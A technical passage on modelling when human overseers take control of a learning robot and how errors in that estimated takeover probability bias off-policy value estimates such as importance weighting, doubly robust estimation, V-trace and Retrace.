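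Six algorithms have 720 possible orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The human order is less certain, because it comes from four people and two tasks, and two of the six algorithms are versions of Q-OIL with and without a copying term. If another four people had swapped two neighbouring algorithms, the correlation would have been 1 − 6 × 2/(6 × 35) = 0.94. The probit gate of Korkmaz and Bıyık was not among the gates tested. The experiment gives good reason to test algorithms under more than one gate, and some reason to include a progress gate.

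### A good predictor can be a weak propensity

Reproducing a ranking and supplying importance weights are different jobs. The held-out scores show how much the progress gate knows about the probability of a takeover. The random gate's precision equals the overall takeover rate, b = 0.0837. With precision P and recall R, and assuming that the gate flags exactly the stalled steps, the share of flagged steps is

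bR/P = 0.0837 × 0.606/0.175 = 0.29

The takeover probability at a flagged step is the precision, 0.175. At the other steps it is

b(1 − R)/(1 − bR/P) = 0.0837 × 0.394/0.71 = 0.046

The progress gate therefore separates steps with a takeover probability of about 0.175 from steps with about 0.046. For the action-shortfall gate, the two probabilities are 0.114 and 0.069. Compared with a constant prediction of 0.084, the progress gate reduces the log loss by 7%, from 0.288 to 0.268. Its flag weights would be 1.21 and 1.05. Most stalls pass without a takeover, and about 40% of takeovers happen without a stall. These mismatches may be due to chance, differences between people, or something that the overseer saw but the log doesn't record.

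Tuning for F1 does not help here, because F1 depends on which steps the gate flags and ignores the probabilities attached to them. Changing the levels to 0.9 and 0.1 would leave the score as it is. The published settings for the simulated overseer are α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. With 29% of steps stalled, they average 0.44, five times the takeover rate in the held-out data. Such an overseer may serve for comparing algorithms, but an analyst who put those numbers into a weight would get 2.5 where the data imply 1.21. (The next section traces what errors of this kind do to a value estimate.)

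The held-out rate of 8.4% is lower than the roughly 20% of steps that humans controlled over the whole study. It may count a narrower event, such as steps near the beginning of a takeover, or come from runs with fewer interventions. The takeover factor should include only the probability of a new takeover given that the agent has control. To make the progress gate usable, one would keep the window and the stall threshold as inputs to a logistic regression, add the other logged variables, and fit the takeover probabilities by minimizing log loss.

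### Delay between cause and takeover

People need time to notice a mistake and reach for the controls. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) present Sirius, a system in which a robot arm learns from the corrections of an operator who supervises it during its actual work. They measured an average reaction time of two seconds, or about 15 robot actions, using their own operator, with one person per task. Sirius marks the 15 steps before each takeover as suspect and excludes them from what the robot copies.

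As with a veto, a delay can link a takeover to the wrong step. Suppose that overseers react to a tilted card 15 steps after it tilts, and that in half of the cases the card has straightened by then. A gate that depends only on the current state would attribute half of the takeovers to straight cards. Adding earlier states to the gate's inputs addresses this, while the label stays on the step at which control changed, because the weight applies there. Held-out log loss can be used to choose how many earlier states to include. The three previous time steps that Korkmaz and Bıyık include in most of their tasks would cover only 0.4 seconds at Sirius's step rate.

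The delay before a takeover also varies. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models an overseer who adds up the robot's errors over a recent window, for instance 30 steps, and takes over when the total passes a threshold. If every step adds an error of 0.1, a threshold of 1 leads to a takeover after about 10 steps and a threshold of 2 after about 20. With a threshold of 4, the overseer never intervenes, because the total over 30 steps stops near 3. A high threshold therefore represents a distracted overseer, who still takes over at once after a serious error.

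A fixed threshold makes every takeover probability 0 or 1, but a threshold that varies between occasions allows values in between. If the threshold is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 and the total rises by 0.1 per step, an overseer who has not yet reacted at a total of C has a threshold between C and 3. The hazard, or probability of a takeover at the next step given none so far, is then 0.1/(3 − C), which is 0.05 at a total of 1, 0.1 at 2 and 0.2 at 2.5. A takeover therefore becomes more likely the longer an error persists, which neither a gate on the current state nor a two-level gate can express.

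In simulated driving, Zhu and colleagues asked the human overseer to grade each takeover in hindsight, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or could not be prevented. Their method uses the grades to learn the cost of each action. On a motorway task, cars trained with these grades crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 58% when the method used the delay the researchers had requested instead of the one the overseer reported, and 85% for HG-DAgger. People therefore seem able to report roughly how late they were. The grade cannot be an input to the gate, because steps without a takeover have no grade, but it can help in choosing how much history to include.

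A second experiment, with a simulated humanoid and a program acting as overseer, isolated the effect of delay on HG-DAgger. With datasets of equal size, the average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for medium delays and 3,343 for long delays. Late corrections teach the policy how to recover from a large error but give it little information about how to avoid one.

### Differences between operators

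Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, eleven were intermediates with some background in AI or robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same prerecorded run until they stepped in by giving the robot a new waypoint, so the differences in timing came from the operators. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They cited obvious signs such as a robot stuck at a wall, while more experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck, because it sometimes solved the problem alone.

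The novices stepped in early, but the area the robot explored after their waypoints did not differ significantly from the area it explored alone. Differences among the four tunnels accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as differences among the expertise groups. Each participant could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have made some people hold back. The average for the experienced operators is uncertain because there were only five of them.

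An analyst with several overseers could fit one gate per person, but some people will have few takeovers. An overseer with none in 50 steps would get g = 0, which is surely too low. As a compromise, the analyst can add takeovers and steps at the group's average rate to each person's record. If the group takes over on 8% of steps and the analyst adds 8 takeovers in 100 steps, the estimate for this overseer is (0 + 8)/(50 + 100) = 0.053. For an overseer with 300 takeovers in 2,000 steps, the same addition changes the estimate only from 0.150 to 0.147. Within each kind of state, a hierarchical logistic regression similarly pulls each person's estimate toward the group's, using common coefficients and an adjustment for each person. It suits data such as those of Teegavarapu and colleagues, where the same pattern appeared in all eight people but its strength could differ.

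### Drift

Over three rounds of deployment, the share of human-controlled steps in Sirius fell. Part of such a fall would occur even with a fixed gate, because a better robot gets into trouble less often. Suppose the overseer takes over on 25% of steps with a tilted card and 1% of other steps. If training cuts the share of steps with a tilted card from 10% to 2%, the takeover rate falls from 3.4% to 1.5%. If the log shows 0.8%, the overseer's takeover rule has changed too. Fitting a gate to the first round and checking its calibration on the third makes this comparison for every kind of state at once.

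It is hard to guess whether an overseer's threshold will rise or fall during training. Zhu and colleagues assume that overseers grow less attentive as they come to trust the robot, so they raise their overseer's threshold during training. An earlier user study by Wang and colleagues found the reverse in one respect, as people tended to correct a robot earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when it looked more competent. Experienced operators in the tunnels waited longer, but their experience was with robots in general, which is different from watching one robot improve.

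In the probit gate, drift can be modelled as change in the mental model π̂. An overseer whose belief lags behind the robot's progress keeps taking over at the old rate, then takes over less often as the belief catches up. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the belief is accurate and leave false beliefs to later work. A plain classifier can take the training round as an input, which lets the overall takeover rate change between rounds while the whole log is still used to estimate a common pattern. Fitting a separate gate to each round works only if every round contains enough takeovers.

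### Written protocols

The gate also depends on the instructions and incentives that researchers give operators. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake slowed learning, because the robot came to rely on help. They therefore wrote a standard procedure for when operators should intervene, partly to make the comparison between algorithms fair. Wang and colleagues promised participants a bonus that grew with the number of successful trials, which gave participants a reason to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık let participants decide how often to intervene. A fitted gate describes how people intervene under the protocol used to collect the data, so a team that changes its protocol should expect to refit the gate.

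A protocol can make operators more consistent but also make the gate harder to use for weighting. If operators must take over after three seconds without progress and 95% comply, the agent's steps at that point get a weight of 20. A protocol with a random element avoids this. For example, once a stall begins, the software could signal the operator to take over with probability 0.1 at each step. If the operator steps in when signalled and not otherwise, the takeover probability at each step of the stall is 0.1 by design. The analyst must still compare signals with takeovers, because an operator who also steps in on 3% of the steps without a signal has an actual gate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127.

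## How errors in the estimated takeover rule bias the value

If the software tells an operator to take over with probability 0.1 per step, but the operator does so with probability 0.127, each flag weight is 1.111 instead of 1.145, or 3% too low. In an attempt with 20 stalled steps, these errors multiply to 0.97²⁰, so one that the agent completes alone gets 54% of its proper weight. This error does not require hidden hazards. The rest of this section assumes that the log contains everything the overseer reacts to and that only ĝ, the estimate of g, is wrong.

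### From one step to many

Take a single decision in state s. The agent keeps control with probability 1 − g(s), its outcome then averages V_A(s), the value of the agent acting alone from that state, and the analyst multiplies the outcome by 1/(1 − ĝ(s)). The estimate therefore averages (1 − g(s)) V_A(s)/(1 − ĝ(s)) over states, when it should average V_A(s). The difference is the bias:

E[((1 − g(s))/(1 − ĝ(s)) − 1) V_A(s)] = E[(ĝ(s) − g(s))/(1 − ĝ(s)) × V_A(s)]

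If returns are positive, a gate estimate that is too high everywhere inflates the value, and one that is too low everywhere deflates it. Because the weight divides by one minus the estimated g, the same absolute error distorts it much more where takeovers are common. Estimating 0.15 when g is 0.10 raises the weight by 6%, but estimating 0.95 when g is 0.90 doubles it.

Over several steps the ratios multiply. Write ρ(s) = (1 − g(s))/(1 − ĝ(s)). The reward at step t then enters the estimate with the extra factor ρ(s₀)ρ(s₁)…ρ(s_t). With g = 0.10 in every state and 20 steps, the estimate as a share of the true value is:

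| ĝ | ρ per step | Reward only at the end | Reward spread evenly over the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.947 | 34% | 59% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 1.059 | 314% | 192% |

Spreading the reward helps because early rewards carry fewer factors. Robot tasks with a single reward for success get no such relief.

To keep the error of the 20-step estimate below 10%, ĝ may exceed 0.10 by at most about 0.004. Estimating g by counting takeovers in a separate log of n agent-controlled steps gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/n), so reducing the standard error to that tolerance takes about 5,000 steps for one kind of state. For a 100-step estimate, the tolerance is 0.0009 and the log needs about 120,000 steps.

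Errors of opposite sign cancel only if they fall in the same attempt. If ĝ is 0.05 on half the steps of each attempt and 0.15 on the other half, the product is 1.03. If instead ĝ is 0.05 throughout half of the attempts and 0.15 throughout the others, the estimate averages (0.34 + 3.14)/2 = 1.74 times the true value, even though ĝ is right on average.

### The worst case

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove a general bound of this kind. Suppose rewards are never negative, an episode lasts H steps, and the estimated behaviour policy differs from the true one by a relative error of at most δ for every state and action. If the estimate comes from data other than the episodes it is applied to, the bias is at most

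max{(1/(1 − δ))^H − 1, 1 − (1/(1 + δ))^H} × (true value)

The first term grows exponentially with H, while the second never exceeds 1 because an estimate built from non-negative rewards cannot be negative. The same argument applies to the flag weight if δ is the relative error in 1 − g. With g = 0.10 and ĝ = 0.15, δ is 0.05/0.90 = 0.056, and the bound for 20 steps is an excess of 214%, which the example in the table reaches exactly.

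Liu and colleagues use a tree of decisions to show that exponential growth is not an artefact of a loose proof. At each of H steps there are two actions, and only the path that always takes the first one ends in a reward of 1. The target policy always takes the first action, so its value is 1. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, but the estimated policy gives the first action a probability of (1 − δ)/2 along the rewarded path. The importance-sampling estimate therefore has an expected value of (1 − δ)^−H. With δ = 0.1, that is 8.2 after 20 steps and 194 after 50. If the first action means that the agent keeps control, the example describes an overseer who takes over on half of all steps and an analyst who estimates the agent's chance of keeping control as 0.45 instead of 0.5.

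The mixture weight is less sensitive to the gate, because the gate enters it only through the difference between the two policies:

μ̂(a|s) − μ(a|s) = (ĝ(s) − g(s)) (π_H(a|s) − π_A(a|s))

If the human acts exactly as the agent would, an error in the takeover probability g does not affect the mixture weight. Suppose instead that π_A = (0.8, 0.2), π_H = (0.1, 0.9) and g = 0.3, but the analyst uses 0.35. Both weights should average 1. The flag weight averages 0.7/0.65 = 1.08 per step and 2.10 after ten steps. The mixture weight averages 0.59 × 0.8/0.555 + 0.41 × 0.2/0.445 = 1.03 per step and 1.41 after ten. The mixture weight's smaller bias assumes that the analyst has π_H right, and an error in π_H adds its own bias.

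### What normalising the weights repairs

A standard remedy for weights of the wrong size is to divide the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of attempts. The estimate at each step is then the weighted average reward, Σ W_t r_t / Σ W_t. If ρ is the same in every state, it cancels from the numerator and denominator. In the 20-step example, both 34% and 314% become 100%.

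A gate that is wrong by different amounts in different states doesn't benefit in this way. Suppose that half of attempts start in a calm state, where the overseer takes over with probability 0.1 and the agent alone succeeds 90% of the time. The other half start in a risky state, where the probabilities are 0.5 and 20%. The agent's true value is 0.55. An analyst who ignores the state estimates a constant gate of 0.3, which is the correct average:

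| Per 100 attempts | Calm | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Agent keeps control | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Agent's successes | 40.5 | 5 | 45.5 |
| Successes, correct weights (1.11 and 2) | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Successes, constant weight (1.43) | 57.9 | 7.1 | 65 |

The constant gate gives 0.65. Normalising changes nothing, because the 70 weights of 1.43 already add up to 100. In general, the normalised estimate for one decision differs from the truth by

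Cov(ρ(s), V_A(s)) / E[ρ(s)]

so what remains after normalising is the part of the gate's error that goes along with the agent's prospects. Here ρ is 1.29 in calm states and 0.71 in risky ones, and the covariance is 0.10. A model that smooths over differences between states tends to err in this direction, since it puts g too low exactly where overseers intervene most.

Normalising can also hide the error caused by a bad gate. Suppose each attempt stays calm or risky for five steps, with the same takeover probabilities at every step and the same success rates for the whole attempt. The constant gate then gives an unnormalised estimate of 1.60, which is impossible for a success rate. Normalising reduces it to 0.86, which looks plausible but is close to the value of the calm attempts alone.

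In a test with normalised weights, Liu and colleagues had an agent move around a two-dimensional map for 15 steps, choosing among five moves. They estimated the behaviour policy by averaging over similar states, with varying amounts of data. An average absolute error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

### Adding a model of the agent's value

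The bias formula for one decision multiplies the gate's error by V_A(s). If something much smaller than V_A(s) stood in its place, the same gate error would matter less. Doubly robust estimation does this by predicting the agent's value first and using the weights only for what the prediction misses. With a value model V̂(s), the estimate for one decision is the average over attempts of

V̂(s) + 1[G = 0]/(1 − ĝ(s)) × (Y − V̂(s))

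where Y is the outcome. In state s the second term averages ρ(s)(V_A(s) − V̂(s)). Subtracting V_A(s) from the total leaves

error = E[(ρ(s) − 1)(V_A(s) − V̂(s))]

This error is a product of the gate's error and the value model's error, so it vanishes if either is correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. In the calm and risky example, suppose V̂ is correct for calm states but 0.3 instead of 0.2 for risky ones. The value model alone gives an estimate of 0.60, and the constant gate alone gives 0.65. Together they give 0.564, with an error of 0.5 × (−0.286) × (−0.1) = 0.014.

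The doubly robust estimate corrects the bias only if the gate and the value model have different errors. An analyst who leaves risk out of the gate may well leave it out of the value model too. The agent succeeds in 45.5 of its 70 attempts, so such a model predicts 0.65 everywhere. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.5 × 0.286 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.286 × 0.45 = 0.10 too high, which is no improvement.

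For a sequence of decisions, the correction applies at every step to the difference between successive predictions:

V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ W_t (r_t + γV̂(s_t+1) − V̂(s_t)), summed over steps t

Working backwards from the last step gives the error as

Σ γᵗ E_A[ρ(s₀)…ρ(s_t−1) (ρ(s_t) − 1)(V_A(s_t) − V̂(s_t))]

where E_A averages over attempts by the agent alone. Each term still contains a product of the two errors, but the gate's errors at earlier steps multiply it. In the 20-step example with ĝ = 0.15, a value model that is 5% too low throughout leaves an error of 0.05 × (3.14 − 1) = 11% of the true value. That is far better than 214%, though the exponential factor has not gone away.

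The evidence on real data is less tidy. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used hospital records of sepsis patients, where nobody knows the doctors' probabilities for the 25 combinations of drug doses. To get a known answer, they split the patients into two groups and treated the doctors' behaviour in one group as the target, so that its average return was the truth. They split either at random or by putting half of the patients who never received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, into the target group. Two models supplied the probabilities: a neural network and a nearest-neighbour average over similar patients. The mean squared errors were:

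| Split | Normalised weights, neighbours | Normalised weights, network | Doubly robust, neighbours | Doubly robust, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.48 | 4.04 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| By treatment | 2.04 | 4.65 | 3.90 | 3.90 |

As the theory suggests, the doubly robust estimates hardly depended on which model supplied the probabilities. In the split by treatment, the value model alone had an error of 3.87, and adding the weights did not correct it. In the random split, the value model alone had an error of only 0.177, but adding the weights made the estimate much worse. Raghu and colleagues say that the value model dominates the doubly robust results, which fits the split by treatment but not the random split.

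Long episodes can have the same effect even with exact probabilities. Liu and colleagues balanced a simulated pole on a cart, with a behaviour policy that acted at random on 20% of steps. Adding weights raised the root mean squared error of their value model from 0.41 to 1.36 over about 190 steps, but cut it from 0.078 to 0.021 over about 23 steps. The products of the weights are much smaller when overseers rarely intervene, so the weights should remain useful over longer episodes.

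### Fitting the gate to the same log

The bound of Liu and colleagues assumes that the estimated probabilities come from other data. Estimating them from the evaluation log itself can give a lower standard error than using the true gate. If the log contains n_s attempts in state s and the agent kept control in m_s of them, the estimated weight is n_s/m_s. The weighted outcomes in that state then add up to n_s times the agent's average outcome there, so chance variation in the number of takeovers has no effect. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that for single decisions the resulting value estimate is identical to a doubly robust one whose value model consists of the sample averages. With 100 attempts in the calm and risky example, the standard error is 0.063 with the true gate and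 about 0.058 with the gate estimated by counting.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, tested the idea over whole episodes. In a small grid world, probabilities estimated from the evaluation log gave lower errors than the true ones for ordinary weights, normalised weights and a doubly robust method. Estimating the probabilities from a separate dataset did worse than using the true ones when data were scarce and caught up as the sample grew. Estimating them from the evaluation log plus extra data also did worse than using the log alone. The gain comes from matching the chance variation in the evaluation log, which other data don't share.

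Their proof assumes that the family of models the analyst fits contains the true behaviour policy, and they leave the other case open. The calm and risky example shows what can happen when the assumption fails. A constant gate fitted to the evaluation log is about 0.3 and gives an estimate of about 0.65, however the analyst divides the data. At 10,000 attempts, the standard error is below 0.01, but the error is still 0.10. Fitting on the same data removes chance imbalance in the variables that the model includes, but not systematic imbalance in a variable that it omits. Zhou and colleagues extend the theory to flexible models whose misfit shrinks quickly enough as data accumulate, but the misfit of a gate that omits risk doesn't shrink.

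A model that is too flexible biases the estimate in the other direction. In the extreme case, a gate that memorises the log assigns ĝ = 0 to every step where the agent kept control, so all the weights are 1. In the example, the estimate is then 45.5/100 = 0.455. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a simulated one-legged robot, where the estimate moved from too high to too low as their neural network trained. The network with the lowest error on held-out data did not give the best value estimate, though its estimate was still better than the one from the true probabilities. They suggest choosing the form of the model on separate data and then fitting it to the evaluation data. A team with a takeover log could likewise choose the gate's inputs using held-out runs and then refit the gate on the runs it wants to evaluate.

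Zhou and colleagues also explain why adding history can help even when the true policy ignores it. Richer models match more of the log's accidents, so the variance in large samples falls as the history gets longer. The price is a larger bias in small samples, for which their bound contains the factor

(k + 1) C^(2T) / n^(3/2)

where k is the number of past steps in the model, T the horizon, n the number of episodes and C the largest ratio of target to estimated probability. For a flag weight, C is 1/(1 − ĝ). With T = 20, C^(2T) is 2.2 if ĝ is 0.02, 68 if it is 0.1 and about 1.6 million if it is 0.3. Long histories are therefore a reasonable luxury with an overseer who seldom intervenes, and a risky one with a busy overseer and a few dozen attempts.

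They propose choosing the history length that minimises 2n times the estimated variance combined with a penalty of log n for each extra step. The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would favour long histories, but their explanation makes sense only if the penalty is added. If the takeover rule depends on history, the chosen length also affects bias, because leaving out a stall that the overseer reacts to creates the same bias as the constant gate.

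### Learning rules with capped weights

Errors in the estimated gate affect V-trace and Retrace differently from a plain weighted average, because these multi-step rules multiply prediction errors by capped importance ratios and repeat the update many times.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace for a system in which many copies of an agent collect experience while a central program updates the policy. The copies always lag slightly behind the updated policy, so the data are off-policy. V-trace multiplies each prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), by min(ρ̄, π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), where ρ̄ is a cap unrelated to the gate error ρ(s). Learning settles where the weighted errors average zero, which is at the value of a policy proportional to min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)). With no cap, this is the target policy π. A second cap, c̄, limits how far an error at one step changes estimates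 for earlier steps, and affects only the speed of learning.

If the software uses a wrong μ̂, the data still come from the true μ, and the same condition gives a policy proportional to

μ(a|s) min(ρ̄, π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s))

For the tilted card, where the true gate is 0.25 and the human always lifts, V-trace learns these values for the agent:

| Assumed gate | No cap | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
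| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 (true) | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

*Reinforcement Learning* reports that a cap of 1 worked best in the original experiments, but this cap introduces a small bias even when the gate is right. The mistake in the first row is easy to make. In IMPALA, each copy of the agent sends its own action probabilities along with its experience, and these are the correct μ. If a person can take over and the software keeps recording the agent's probabilities, every ratio is 1, and V-trace learns 0.54, the value of agent and overseer together.

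Every wrong gate in the table still gives the value of some real policy, because each update compares a prediction with what followed, which normalises the ratios in every state. With the flag weight, the gate's error can cancel completely. If the gate depends only on the state, the weighted prediction errors in a state average to ρ(s) times the agent's own average error, which is zero when V = V_A, whatever ĝ the analyst used. This holds when V has a separate entry for each state. A neural network that shares parameters between states has to trade off errors in one state against errors in another, and the weights affect that trade-off.

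Retrace, by Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, learns action values. Each later prediction error changes an earlier estimate by a product of factors, called traces, one for each step in between:

c = λ min(1, π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The prediction error already averages over the target policy's next action, so the true action values make it zero on average whatever the traces are. A wrong gate therefore leaves the correct answer in place. It can affect whether learning gets there. Munos and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, provided that no trace exceeds π(a|s)/μ(a|s), with μ the true behaviour policy.

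For a lift at the tilted card, that limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With λ = 1, an assumed gate of 0.10 gives an estimated lift probability of 0.28 and a trace of 0.2/0.28 = 0.71, which exceeds the limit. Learning may still converge, but the proof no longer guarantees it. An assumed gate of 0.50 gives a trace of 0.33, which is within the limit but passes less information back.

In Retrace, guessing the gate too high is always safe when the target is the agent policy and π_H is correct. For an action that the human takes no more often than the agent, π_A/μ is at least 1, and the cap keeps the trace from exceeding this ratio. For an action that the human takes more often, a higher ĝ raises μ̂ and shortens the trace. An analyst who is unsure of the gate can therefore guess high in Retrace, though learning will be slower. In V-trace with mixture weights, an error in either direction changes the value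 learned.

Two of the methods that Munos and colleagues compare with Retrace need less information about the gate. Tree-backup uses the trace λπ(a|s), which never exceeds π/μ, so it needs no estimate of the gate. However, its traces are shorter. With λ = 1 and an agent that pushes 80% of the time, the product after five pushes is 0.33 even if nobody ever takes over. Another method uses the constant trace λ and converges if λ < (1 − γ)/(γε), where ε is the largest difference between π and μ in any state, summed over actions. For a takeover log, ε is at most twice the highest takeover probability. If that probability is 0.05, the method converges for any λ up to 1 when γ = 0.9, but the limit on λ falls to about 0.1 when γ = 0.99.

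### Checking a fitted gate

The quickest check of the gate is whether the flag weight W_t averages 1 over all attempts at every step t, counting attempts with a takeover as 0, as it does when the gate is right. Q-OIL's progress gate, with its published levels, reproduced the human ranking of algorithms but would fail this check after one step, with a mean of about 1.7 on the study's held-out data. The constant gate for calm and risky attempts has a mean weight of exactly 1 at the first step. After five steps in which each attempt stays calm or risky, the mean is 1.85, so the check should cover the whole horizon.

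The mean weight is noisy when attempts are long. With g = 0.1 and 20 steps, only 12% of attempts have no takeover, and each of these has a weight of 8.2. Over 1,000 attempts, the mean has a standard error of 0.085, so a mean of 1.1 is within normal sampling error. A gate estimated by counting takeovers in the same log always gives a mean weight of 1, so the check is useful only on held-out runs.

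Covariate balance is a stricter test. For any logged feature x, such as the tilt of the card, a correct gate satisfies

E[W_t x(s_t)] = E[W_t−1 x(s_t)]

with W₋₁ = 1. The right-hand side describes the attempts just before the overseer's decision at step t, and the left-hand side those in which the agent then kept control, reweighted to stand for all of them. In the calm and risky example, 50% of attempts are risky before the decision, but only 36% of the reweighted ones are. The test needs no outcomes, so an analyst can improve the gate before looking at the estimated value. Features that predict the agent's success matter most, because imbalance in the others does not bias the value.

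Calibration by group looks at the gate directly. The constant gate predicts takeovers on 30% of risky states, and the log shows 50%. Raghu and colleagues found that grouping matters on the sepsis data. They measured the distance between predicted and observed treatment probabilities, which for a gate with two options would be the absolute error in g, and sorted the patients by a severity score:

| Severity | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
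|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

The network's error doubled from the mildest cases to the most severe, where there were fewer patients to learn from. Takeover logs are likely to have the same problem, since dangerous states are rare and have the highest g. The comparison may unfairly favour the nearest-neighbour model, because the observed probabilities were averages over similar held-out patients. However, the value estimates from normalised weights also favoured that model, and they don't depend on those probabilities.

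One can also recalibrate the weights themselves, as *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for weights based on how often each policy visits a state and action. The mean error of the value estimates fell from 2.99 to 0.710 on D4RL, a standard collection of logged control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on the cart-and-pole task.

Refitting the gate with a richer history tests whether the simpler version left something out. If the simple gate is adequate, adding the last few states should change the precision of a large-sample estimate but barely change its value. In the example, adding the risk indicator moves the estimate from 0.65 to 0.55. A shift is harder to interpret in a small log, because the richer model has more small-sample bias. Refitting both gates on resampled attempts shows how large a shift chance alone would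 produce.

The split Raghu and colleagues used suggests a way to test estimated gates against a known success rate. Suppose two overseers, A and B, supervise the same agent on similar attempts and act alike once they have control. Weighting A's log by (1 − g_B)/(1 − g_A) on the agent's steps and by g_B/g_A on the human's steps should reproduce the success rate in B's log. A clear mismatch means that at least one of the estimated gates is wrong or that the overseers differ in more than when they take over.
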